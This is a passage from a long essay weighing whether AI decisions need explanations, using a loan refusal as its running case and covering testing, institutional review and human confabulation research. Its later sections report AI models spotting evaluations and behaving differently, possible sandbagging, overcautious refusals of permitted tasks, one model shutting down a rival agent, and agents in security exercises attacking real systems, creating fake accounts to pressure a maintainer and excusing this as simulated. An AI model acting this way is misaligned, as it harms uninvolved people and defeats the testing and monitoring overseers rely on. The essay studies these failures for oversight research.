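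Peters also defends people's hunches. When a doctor is sure of a diagnosis but cannot say why, her intuition may come from reasons she once learned and practised until she no longer had to think about them. He acknowledges that people absorb prejudices in the same way, but he still thinks opacity is less troubling when it grew out of reasons than when it grew out of correlations in data.

He argues only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines, and he leaves open which are more accurate overall. But some of his support is doubtful. He says people must usually be right about their reasons, because their colleagues seldom have to criticise them for inconsistency. That inference works for a recruiter who openly contradicts herself, but not for an officer whose decisions vary with the clouds, because the effect on approval rates was too small for a colleague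 to notice. An officer who refuses Li Wei because of her score of 584, and approves someone with the same score on a bright morning, may never be criticised for it.

Mindshaping also does not help Li Wei. Peters accepts that people cannot change the past, so the officer's new consistency will not make his explanation of her refusal any more accurate. That consistency could even do harm if the reason he made up is bad and he now applies it to everybody.

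A defender of equal standards could add that Peters compares a lone person with a lone machine, and says his argument excludes combinations of the two. Li Wei, however, is dealing with a bank, whose engineers can correct a model when its explanations don't match its decisions. This is a good answer where engineers actually check. It gives lenders a reason to set up such checks, and to tell applicants when they have none, because people may trust a machine's reasons on the assumption that its decisions will be consistent with them.

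### Language models and their own reasons

Peters wrote about systems that cannot respond to their own explanations, but a language model can. It writes both the reasons and the decision. Its chain of thought can shape the verdict, and its reasons for one verdict can shape the next one in the same conversation. If Gemma wrote that a score of 584 was too low and then assessed an applicant with a score of 570, the earlier sentence would be part of its input and might well make a refusal more likely.

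This influence is weaker than the recruiter's commitment in two respects. First, a lender would probably start a new conversation for each application, so Gemma would no longer have the reason it gave Li Wei when it assessed the next applicant, whereas the recruiter remembers hers from one day to the next. Second, the model does not have to answer to colleagues, who would expect an explanation from a person who abandoned a stated principle as readily as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did in the swerving dilemma.

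Training can have a more lasting effect. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on material about good conduct and the reasons for it. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits.

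These results weaken Peters's contrast between hunches that come from reasons and machine processes that come from bare correlations. A model that behaves better in its own dilemmas after learning to advise people on theirs is somewhat like a doctor whose training has become intuition. But the experiments tested behavior, and they do not show that the reasons a model gives for a decision are the ones that produced it. The models also did not regulate themselves, because Anthropic chose the material and trained them on it, much as a medical school trains doctors. Peters's recruiter, by contrast, holds herself to what she has said without anyone retraining her.

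His reply still supports a narrower claim. A language model can respond to reasons, but the reason it gives for one decision does not reliably constrain the next. A lender could make up for this by recording every reason the model gives and comparing it with later decisions. If Gemma refuses Li Wei because a score of 584 is too low, the bank's software could flag every approval of a similar applicant with a lower score. Hardly any bank could compare all of its officers' remarks this way, so a well-run machine might be more accountable than a person on this point.

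### Courts, appeals and regulators

That would be the bank's achievement, not the model's. Jocelyn Maclure thinks comparing a single brain with a single network is a mistake, because people rarely rely on one mind when a decision matters. A judge hears both sides and gives reasons in public, and a higher court can review those reasons. Officials work under professional norms and face administrative review. These procedures partly make up for individuals' forgetfulness and bias.

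Maclure therefore wants the law to require any organisation that automates important decisions to show that it can explain and justify them. He derives this duty from public reason, the principle that those who exercise power over others must offer reasons that people of different religions and philosophies could all accept. The opacity of human minds does not excuse the organisation, because nobody expected its employees to justify decisions alone.

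Zerilli and colleagues anticipated part of this. They point out that appeals are narrow, that a party often needs the court's permission to bring one, and that judges seem about as vulnerable as jurors to prejudicial news coverage. Groups ask their members for reasons but may not examine those reasons closely. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if she gave a reason, even one as empty as having to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues admit that a photocopier queue is very different from a public committee. They add that a group may be more transparent than one machine, but it is also more transparent than one person, so machines are not special in this respect.

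Michael Da Silva (2023) gives a better answer: institutions can vouch for machines too. In medicine, a new tool may have to pass clinical trials and satisfy ethics boards and a safety regulator, and a public health system may then review its cost and quality before paying for it. Doctors who use it must follow professional guidelines, and courts can hold them liable for using it on types of patients it was never tested on. None of these bodies needs to know how the tool works. Doctors have long prescribed lithium without knowing exactly how it helps, and few people think they should have waited to find out.

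Da Silva imagines a diagnostic tool that performs well for years on many kinds of patient and serves them better than the average doctor. If an explanation method then produced a bizarre account of which facts about the patients drive the tool's advice, he would investigate but leave the tool on the market. He thinks strictly requiring explainability would deny patients good treatment without making them safer, at least where the risks are fairly low. For tools that keep learning while in use, he would require stronger evidence before they go on sale.

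This answer works for medicine and much else, but less well for Li Wei. A trial can show that a treatment helps most patients because doctors can see who recovers, whereas a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. More importantly, a patient wants to get better, while Li Wei may also want to contest a decision about herself. Approving a model for general use does not settle whether it treated her correctly. If the bank can tell an ombudsman only that its model passed its tests, the ombudsman can review the tests but has no way to review the decision to refuse her.

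Maclure's reply therefore holds where people have a right to challenge individual decisions. But it places the duty on the organisation, which does not always need an explainable model to fulfil it. Maclure himself thinks institutional answers to opacity are often more trustworthy than technical ones. A bank could have an officer decide Li Wei's appeal afresh, without seeing the model's output, and give her reasons for the new decision. Maclure and Da Silva reach opposing conclusions, but both want institutions to justify what they do with AI. They differ over whether an institution can do this when nobody in it can explain how the model reached its decisions.

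### Where a higher standard is fair

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard, but only in two kinds of case. One is when a system can't be described in terms of beliefs and reasons. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures and relies heavily on a feature calculated by multiplying and dividing powers of the colour values of four pixels. The network may be very accurate, but no belief about dogs corresponds to that calculation. An explanation tool might label the feature as something like "floppy ears", but nobody could check whether the label was right. For such systems, they see no choice but to ask for an explanation of the design.

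This is an objection to step 2, since it denies that every AI system can explain itself as people do. One defence is Dennett's own test. He thought it reasonable to describe a system in terms of beliefs if the description reliably predicts what the system will do, and descriptions of people are only approximate too. Language models may often pass this test, since they state their reasons in ordinary language and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that those reasons help people predict their behaviour. Systems like the dog detector may fail the test.

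When a system fails, Günther and Kasirzadeh's proposed remedy would not help the person affected. If Li Wei's refusal depended on such a feature, she would understand a page of algebra no better than the engineers do. A better conclusion is that lenders and public agencies should not let such a system decide cases in which they owe people reasons. Vredenburgh's ban on the most opaque procedures leads to a similar position.

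The other situation is when a design flaw has caused a failure. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had given a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system that relied on that one sensor pushed the nose down. It is accurate to say that the system "believed" the nose was too high, but that description does not identify what to repair. Investigators needed to know that the system depended on a single sensor, so that engineers could change the design.

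Zerilli and colleagues could easily accept this, since they were concerned mainly with what to tell a person who has received a decision, and an accident investigator needs something different. But Günther and Kasirzadeh argue more broadly that society should make consequential decisions as transparent as it reasonably can, and that it can often make a machine more transparent than a brain. People also choose how to design machines, so they bear a responsibility for machines that they do not bear for one another's brains.

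Zerilli and colleagues thought a stricter standard for machines would probably be fair if machines could do much better than people, for example in accuracy. They did not apply this exception to explanation, because they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that they could be, and use the exception to defend a stricter standard for machines as the default. The obvious objection is that a strict rule might keep the most accurate systems out of use, and they accept that this could outweigh their default.

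How much more transparent a machine can be depends on the machine. Investigators could analyze the engineering of the aircraft's control system on paper. Nobody can yet do the same with Gemma, so a rule requiring such an explanation of its design would effectively ban it.

Experiments are much easier to run on a machine than on a person. A bank could submit Li Wei's application to Gemma a thousand times in flawless English and a thousand times with the mistakes, and compare the refusals. The result would show how much her grammar had raised her chance of a refusal, though not how the model works. Nobody could run the same test on the officer, who would remember the application and whose circumstances that afternoon could not be recreated. Researchers can send matched applications to many officers, but that reveals a bias in the group, not what happened to one applicant. It is fair to ask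 a lender that uses a machine for this evidence, even though nobody could ask it of a person, because the lender can easily produce it.

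## The case for trust based on testing and justification

A bank that ran Li Wei's application through Gemma two thousand times would learn how much her grammar mattered without anyone there needing to understand the model. Some philosophers think this kind of outside evidence can support trust without an explanation of how the system works. Most of them want proof that the system is usually right. Others also want people to be able to justify its decisions, and Mommaerts wants the system to have good values.

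### The example of medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on testing more than on explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium that way. Theories about how treatments work have often misled them. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The treated group had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

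London concludes that hospitals should judge an AI system as they judge a drug, by whether it works. Developers would compare it with current practice in trials on real patients, hospitals would use it only for tasks it had passed, and someone would keep checking its accuracy afterwards. He calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" because the extra mistakes would lead to more deaths. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes this as a consistency argument, since it holds AI to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions. The equal-opacity argument has the same form but compares AI with people instead of drugs.

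The hardest case for London's argument is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

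London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to predict who could do without that care, without testing it for that purpose. This defence is fair, but it assumes that the hospital would have noticed that these were different questions, even though the network's accuracy on past records would have looked excellent. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the risk score would have known at once that something needed checking. In this case an explanation was valuable because it suggested which test to run.

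### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the medical argument into a general theory, which they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. The hospital could establish its reliability from four kinds of evidence:

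- comparisons of its results with known solutions and experimental data
- robustness tests, which check whether a result depends on some quirk of the model
- its record of successes and failures in earlier use
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation tools can establish trust in AI, because the tools are opaque too. If another program highlights the parts of a scan that supposedly led to an AI's diagnosis, the doctor has no reason yet to believe that the highlights match what the AI did. She would need an explanation of that program, and then of whatever explained it.

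Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers that developers can check such a tool. They can hide the highlighted features and see whether the first program's performance drops, or compare several tools to see whether they agree. That stops the regress with a test, as a reliabilist would recommend. But Peters thinks reliability is only one of several conditions for trusting an opaque system in science, and he also wants explanations that are faithful enough for the purpose. Durán and Jongsma are closer to him than they first appear. They say their theory "does not require transparency", but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

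They also limit what reliability can justify. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. The algorithm's reliability gives the doctors reason to believe its prediction, but they still have to decide what to do about it. Likewise, even if Gemma could predict perfectly that one in five applicants like Li Wei would fail to repay, the bank would still have to decide whether that was too many.

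Buijsman also objects that accurate advice may not improve decisions. This objection applies less to systems that act without a person in between, and reliability matters most for those systems.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that scientific communities should agree on protocols for certifying how reliably AI systems perform, and that this would do more good than post hoc explanation. One of their arguments is a dilemma. If a second model explained an opaque model completely faithfully, the original would no longer be opaque and would need no explanation tool. If the second model differs from the original in some way that matters, its explanations are either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. The dilemma is sound for full explanations but has less force against partial ones, which can be accurate without being complete.

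### Explaining the decision instead of the decider

Maya Krishnan doubts that opacity is the real problem. She argued in 2020 that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that people want interpretability for other purposes, such as knowing whether a system is accurate or discriminates. They can often pursue those purposes directly. A lender worried about discrimination can examine a model's training data and compare its decisions about different groups without interpreting the model.

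The philosopher Scott Robbins proposed in 2019 that people should ask for an explanation of the decision, not of the doctor or algorithm that made it. Such an explanation is meant to let people check that the decision rested on acceptable considerations. But he argued that anyone who already knows which considerations are acceptable could write them down as rules, and would not need a system that learns from data. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think this does not quite follow. A law school might agree to consider only applicants' college grades and admission-test scores, and still need a learning system to find the best way of combining the two.

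In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) adds a distinction between outputs that people can check and outputs they cannot. If his daughter says she has cleaned her room, he can look, but if she says school was great, he can't check and might ask what made it great. Testing is enough for a program that identifies cancerous moles, because a biopsy can show whether it was right. No test can show that a program picked the best candidate for a job, because reasonable people disagree about what makes a candidate good, and a better one may have been among those it rejected.

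Robbins thinks explanation tools have no ethical value for the second kind of output either, even though they might seem most useful there. In his view, people should debate which considerations ought to count, and a tool that estimates which ones a system used only adds one opaque process to another. If he is right, opaque systems should not be used for decisions of that kind. Lending falls between the two kinds, because a bank can check its predictions only for the people it lends to.

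Babic and colleagues offer the most developed alternative to explanation. They hold that people affected by an automated decision are owed normative reasons, which would justify it, and that motivating reasons are unavailable and unnecessary. Two examples support their claim that trust does not depend on understanding. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials, regulators and doctors' advice, although scientists do not fully understand how it relieves pain, so understanding is not necessary for trust. The second example is a hypothetical algorithm, simple and transparent, that ranks patients for organ transplants on sensible grounds, except that it cuts the chance of fair treatment by a tenth for anyone who drives a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would destroy trust in it, so understanding is not sufficient either.

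Babic and colleagues would review an algorithm's decisions the way an American appeal judge reviews a trial. She usually asks whether the trial judge's written reasons are sound, not what really moved him, which may have been sympathy for the police. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 people waiting for a kidney. The first 50 are white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the other 50 are Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Nobody needs to know how the algorithm works to see that this ranking is very hard to justify. Someone might defend it by showing that the places came from a fair lottery. Babic and colleagues think a lottery could be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not for organs in ordinary circumstances.

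Advocates of this approach doubt that a machine can settle which values should take priority, so the justification would have to come from people. They would not require one for every decision. High-speed share trading needs none, a patient refused scarce treatment may have a right to one, and in cases between the two a person might have to apply for one.

The red sports car example also supports their opponents' case. People stopped trusting the transplant algorithm because they understood it well enough to find the rule about the car. Suppose an opaque algorithm contained the same rule. The hospital could still give Tom good reasons for his place in the queue, such as his age and his chance of surviving surgery, and those reasons might even justify it. Few patients drive red sports cars and nobody would think to compare them with the rest, so an examination of the whole queue would probably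 miss the rule, and Tom would trust an algorithm he ought to distrust.

Babic and colleagues make a similar concession in a footnote. Evidence that a trial judge had taken a bribe would matter to an appeal judge, however good the written reasons were. A justification therefore depends on assurance that nothing improper affected the result. Li Wei's credit score of 584 justifies a refusal only if her grammar did not tip the decision. The bank could find out by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in grammar. But a finding that her grammar made a refusal more likely would itself be an explanation of the decision, though a very partial one. Justification doesn't require an account of the model's workings, but it does require knowing whether certain factors influenced the decision.

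### Good values as the foundation

On the Aurelis blog, Mommaerts proposes an alternative, alignment with compassion, which he describes as a compass that adapts to circumstances where fixed rules would fail. He believes people earn trust in the same way, rather than by explaining themselves.

This view is partly right, since most people would rather depend on a kind friend who explains herself badly than on an eloquent swindler. But Mommaerts offers no test for whether an AI system is compassionate. The nearest he comes is to say that trust grows out of an experience of coherence, responsiveness and continuity over time, and a competent swindler provides all three until he has taken the money. It is also unclear what a compassionate system would decide in a case like Li Wei's, where a refusal leaves her with a legal bill and an approval might leave her with a debt she cannot repay.

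Researchers use the word "alignment" more narrowly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines it as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits set for it. People can investigate this, and the results so far are a reason not to judge a model's character from a few encounters. According to the Japanese outlet ITmedia (2026), Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5 model sometimes refused tasks it was allowed to do because it judged them harmful. Someone who had seen only those refusals might have thought it had a conscience. But in another experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down one of its rivals.

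Developers hope their systems are aligned, but a claim that a system is aligned needs evidence, so alignment is not really an alternative to testing. The evidence could come from the system's internals, if researchers learn to read them well enough. At present most of it comes from behaviour, and it is unclear how much good behaviour can prove.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital runs dose-AI on 3,000 patients' records and finds no dangerous dose. If the program's true rate of dangerous doses is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5 per cent if *p* is one in 1,000, and smaller if *p* is higher. The hospital can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about one in 1,000.

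The same reasoning works for any number of trials, *n*. The highest rate that the hospital cannot rule out is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies only when no failures have been observed. If one of the 3,000 doses had been dangerous, the upper limit would rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 630.

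An upper limit of one dangerous error in 1,000 cases may be good enough for a program that suggests films, but it is less reassuring for one that sets chemotherapy doses. A hospital group that treated 20,000 patients a year could not rule out 20 dangerous doses annually, even if the program had made no errors in testing. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without an error. A computer could run these quickly, but somebody would have to judge whether each dose was safe. At five minutes per case, that would take 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of one person's working time.

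Testing cannot show that the rarest and worst failures are rare enough. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed this in 1993 for systems such as airliner flight controls, which were meant to have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They assumed that engineers begin with almost no idea of how reliable a program is. After any period without a failure, the program then has only about an even chance of running for the same period again without one. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would first have to observe a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process and backup programs written by separate teams, but did not think it could make up the difference.

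Engineers trust bridges without building thousands of copies and counting collapses because, as London acknowledges, they understand the forces involved, so they need far less testing. More generally, someone who starts with good reason to think a system is safe needs far fewer trials than someone who starts with no idea. Knowing how a system works would be most valuable where failures are rare and disastrous, because testing is weakest there.

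### When conditions change

The limit given by the rule of three applies only to the system tested and the kind of cases used to test it. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, was less reliable at a hospital in Copenhagen than at the New York cancer centre that helped train it. A bank that tested a model on salaried applicants would know little about how it treated people with seasonal work. A new version of the model would need new tests, even if its makers only meant to improve it.

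London's answer is to restrict each system to the tasks it has been shown to do well, as regulators do when they approve a drug for one illness but not another. That works for a program that classifies moles, but much less well for a language model, which people buy to do many kinds of work, including jobs that no tester thought of. Gemma can assess a loan application, write the refusal letter and then advise the applicant on how to appeal. No test set contains a fair sample of everything that people might ask of it, so there is no single failure rate on which the rule of three could set an upper limit.

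The rule also assumes that the cases in use resemble random draws from the test cases, but people who want the system to fail choose their cases deliberately. A fraudster who finds wording that makes a model approve any loan will use it again and share it with others. A failure that turned up once in a million ordinary applications could then become common within a week.

### Systems that recognise a test

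Trusting a system because it passed its tests also means assuming that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Even quite simple software can break this assumption. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly while it lasted. The cars could have passed any number of laboratory tests while emitting up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

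A language model can behave differently under testing without anyone programming it to, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI, and test scenarios may look artificial. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more often than researchers realise. It also warns that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to make its release more likely.

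Recent models seem to recognise tests very often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in one of AISI's alignment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

A model that notices it is being tested may not behave differently, just as a shop assistant who suspects that a customer is an inspector may treat her like everyone else. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, testers need a model that behaves the same whether or not it notices a test. Anthropic's measurements suggest that Mythos 5.2 doesn't quite meet that standard. Anthropic's researchers used tools for reading the model's internals on transcripts from an automated audit. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated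 the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was behaving better than it otherwise would.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure but suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of them. On the most pessimistic assumption, its behaviour in those cases is no evidence of what it would do when it did not suspect a test. That leaves 120 informative tests, and the rule of three then puts the upper limit on its failure rate at one in 40 instead of one in 1,000. The evidence is probably stronger than this, because suspicion may have made little difference in many cases, but more tests of the same sort would not show how much stronger.

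Models can also make the opposite mistake and believe the real world is a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

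Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in a simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In those cases at least, its belief that it was in a test looks more like an excuse than an honest mistake.

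Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to think the scenario is not real. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised, however, is weaker evidence than it seems. Newer models have behaved better in the same kind of exercise, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models noticed the test. The models' behaviour alone cannot settle the question, since both explanations predict it.

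### Staged release, incident reports and outside audits

Defenders of testing can accept all this and reply that nobody should rely on a single test before release. Regulators do not rely on trials alone to trust a drug, and they keep collecting reports of side effects for years. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes a similar combination of checks for AI, with audits before a model's release, monitoring during use, and investigations when something goes wrong.

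Staged release is the simplest of these safeguards. A hospital could begin by having a doctor check every dose that dose-AI recommends, then only a sample, and give the program more freedom only as its record grows. The cases are real, so the record does not depend on how well testers imitate reality. Littlewood and Strigini's result suggests a sensible pace for expanding use. Handling 1,000 patients without a mistake justifies some confidence about the next 1,000, but very little about the next million. Staged release works when early mistakes are small enough to survive and easy to notice. It gives less protection against a system that behaves well until it has the opportunity to do something drastic, because the early stages are designed to deny it that opportunity.

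Monitoring is supposed to fill this gap. Companies now commonly use one AI model to watch another's actions and chain of thought, and to block an action before it does harm. Monitoring cars in use would have caught Volkswagen, which researchers exposed by measuring emissions on the road. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A monitor that reads the chain of thought also depends on that chain of thought being accurate. If Mythos 5 writes that its target is simulated, the monitor has to judge whether the model has good grounds for saying so. Trust through monitoring is thus partly trust in a kind of explanation, though a machine reads it and no applicant or patient sees it.

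Incident reporting has already brought changes. AISI published an account of the July incident within about a week of identifying it, stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and tightened its monitoring. Anthropic and AISI then published separate investigations on the same day in October, so outsiders can see where they disagree.

However, reports can only cover what somebody notices, and until a failure is noticed, it is missing from the track record on which people base their trust. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes an incident from January 2026 that came to light only after Anthropic had disclosed three others. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke the target of a security exercise and tried eight times to abandon the task, but could not. It then found a stranger's computer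 through an internet connection that the testers had not meant to provide, mistook it for part of the exercise, and gained administrator access.

Outside audits address another weakness, developers' interest in believing their own results. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low". METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from such models was indeed low as of July.

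METR agreed, but for less reassuring reasons. It relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or on evidence that alignment training had worked. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

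The review supports outside audit, because METR found weaknesses that readers of the public report could not have found. It is also an example of trust without explanation, since METR reached its judgement although nobody could say how the models make decisions. But this kind of trust will not last long, because it depends on models not yet being capable of causing a catastrophe, and each more capable model weakens that reason. METR will have further evidence, because Anthropic has signed an agreement for it to investigate all four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during these exercises.

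## How well people can explain their own decisions

People who want testing or justification to replace explanation often add that the explanations people give each other were never worth much either. The equal-opacity argument depends on this psychological claim. If the loan officer who refused Li Wei cannot say what influenced his decision, it seems unfair to ask more of Gemma. Psychologists have studied the question for decades, usually by setting up situations where they know what influenced a choice and then asking the person who made it why they did.

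### Stockings, detergents and a swinging cord

The modern debate began when Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected older experiments and added their own. In the best-known experiment, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

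In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to prompt a particular answer to a later question. The researchers expected students who had learned "ocean" and "moon" to think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

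In an older experiment, published in 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people had been stuck for several minutes, he wandered past and set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, explained his solution by saying he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier had shown some people a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited that one and denied that the real one had helped.

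People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had made the passage more moving.

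Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes, so these results do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. They also acknowledged that the hidden influence was seldom the whole cause. If a cue raises the share of people giving an answer from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway, and a student who said he named Tide because his mother used it may have been right.

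### Defending choices they never made

A more direct way to catch a false explanation is to ask people about something they did not do, or did for a reason they could not have known. Michael Gazzaniga found such a case among patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half produces speech, and each half controls the opposite hand. Each half sees only what is on the opposite side of the point where the eyes are fixed, so an experimenter can show a picture to one half without the other seeing it.

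In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a young patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right. From a set of pictures, his right hand then chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. The shovel matched the snowy scene, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. When asked why he had picked the shovel, he said at once that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does, using the information it has.

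The patient was not lying and showed no sign of doubt. But surgery had cut him off from the information he needed, so his case differs from that of a healthy loan officer. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) traces the later research on ordinary people back to these patients.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 healthy participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) when they happened, and at most 26 per cent even counting everyone who later said they had suspected something. They missed swaps between very different faces about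 as often as swaps between similar ones.

Some participants gave reasons that applied only to the swapped-in face, such as a hair colour that the woman they had chosen did not have. Others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, as when one participant praised a woman's smile although the woman in the photograph now in front of him looked solemn. Independent raters compared explanations of swapped choices with those of real ones and found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may also invent many of their reasons for choices they really made.

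The similarity between the two sets of explanations is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the explanations were so short. They averaged 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, roughly the length of "I thought she had a really nice face". Remarks that short would probably look alike whether people had remembered their reasons or made them up. The experiment does show that a stranger cannot tell a confabulated explanation from a sincere and possibly accurate one by its tone. Of the participants who missed every swap, 84 per cent said they would have noticed such a trick.

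People aren't expected to justify finding one face prettier than another, but they do expect to be able to defend their moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) therefore tried the same approach with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies in Sweden, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. As they turned the page, a slip of paper on the questionnaire stuck to the back of the clipboard, which reversed two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

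The researchers asked participants to read out these answers and explain them. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed opinion, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had stated a few minutes earlier. The participants did have opinions, as the average reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on the scale. They missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original answer was at one of the extremes. Those who said they held strong moral views were no better at noticing. On the current controversies, however, politically active participants noticed more often, and participants in general were more likely to notice a change to an opinion they held strongly.

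It was reasonable for participants to accept the reversed opinion as their own, because their marks on the questionnaire seemed to show that they held it, and people are used to misreading forms. But the arguments they then gave cannot have been the reasons for their original answers. They made up these arguments on the spot, and did it well enough that independent readers could estimate the false rating from the argument alone.

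### Where the reasons come from

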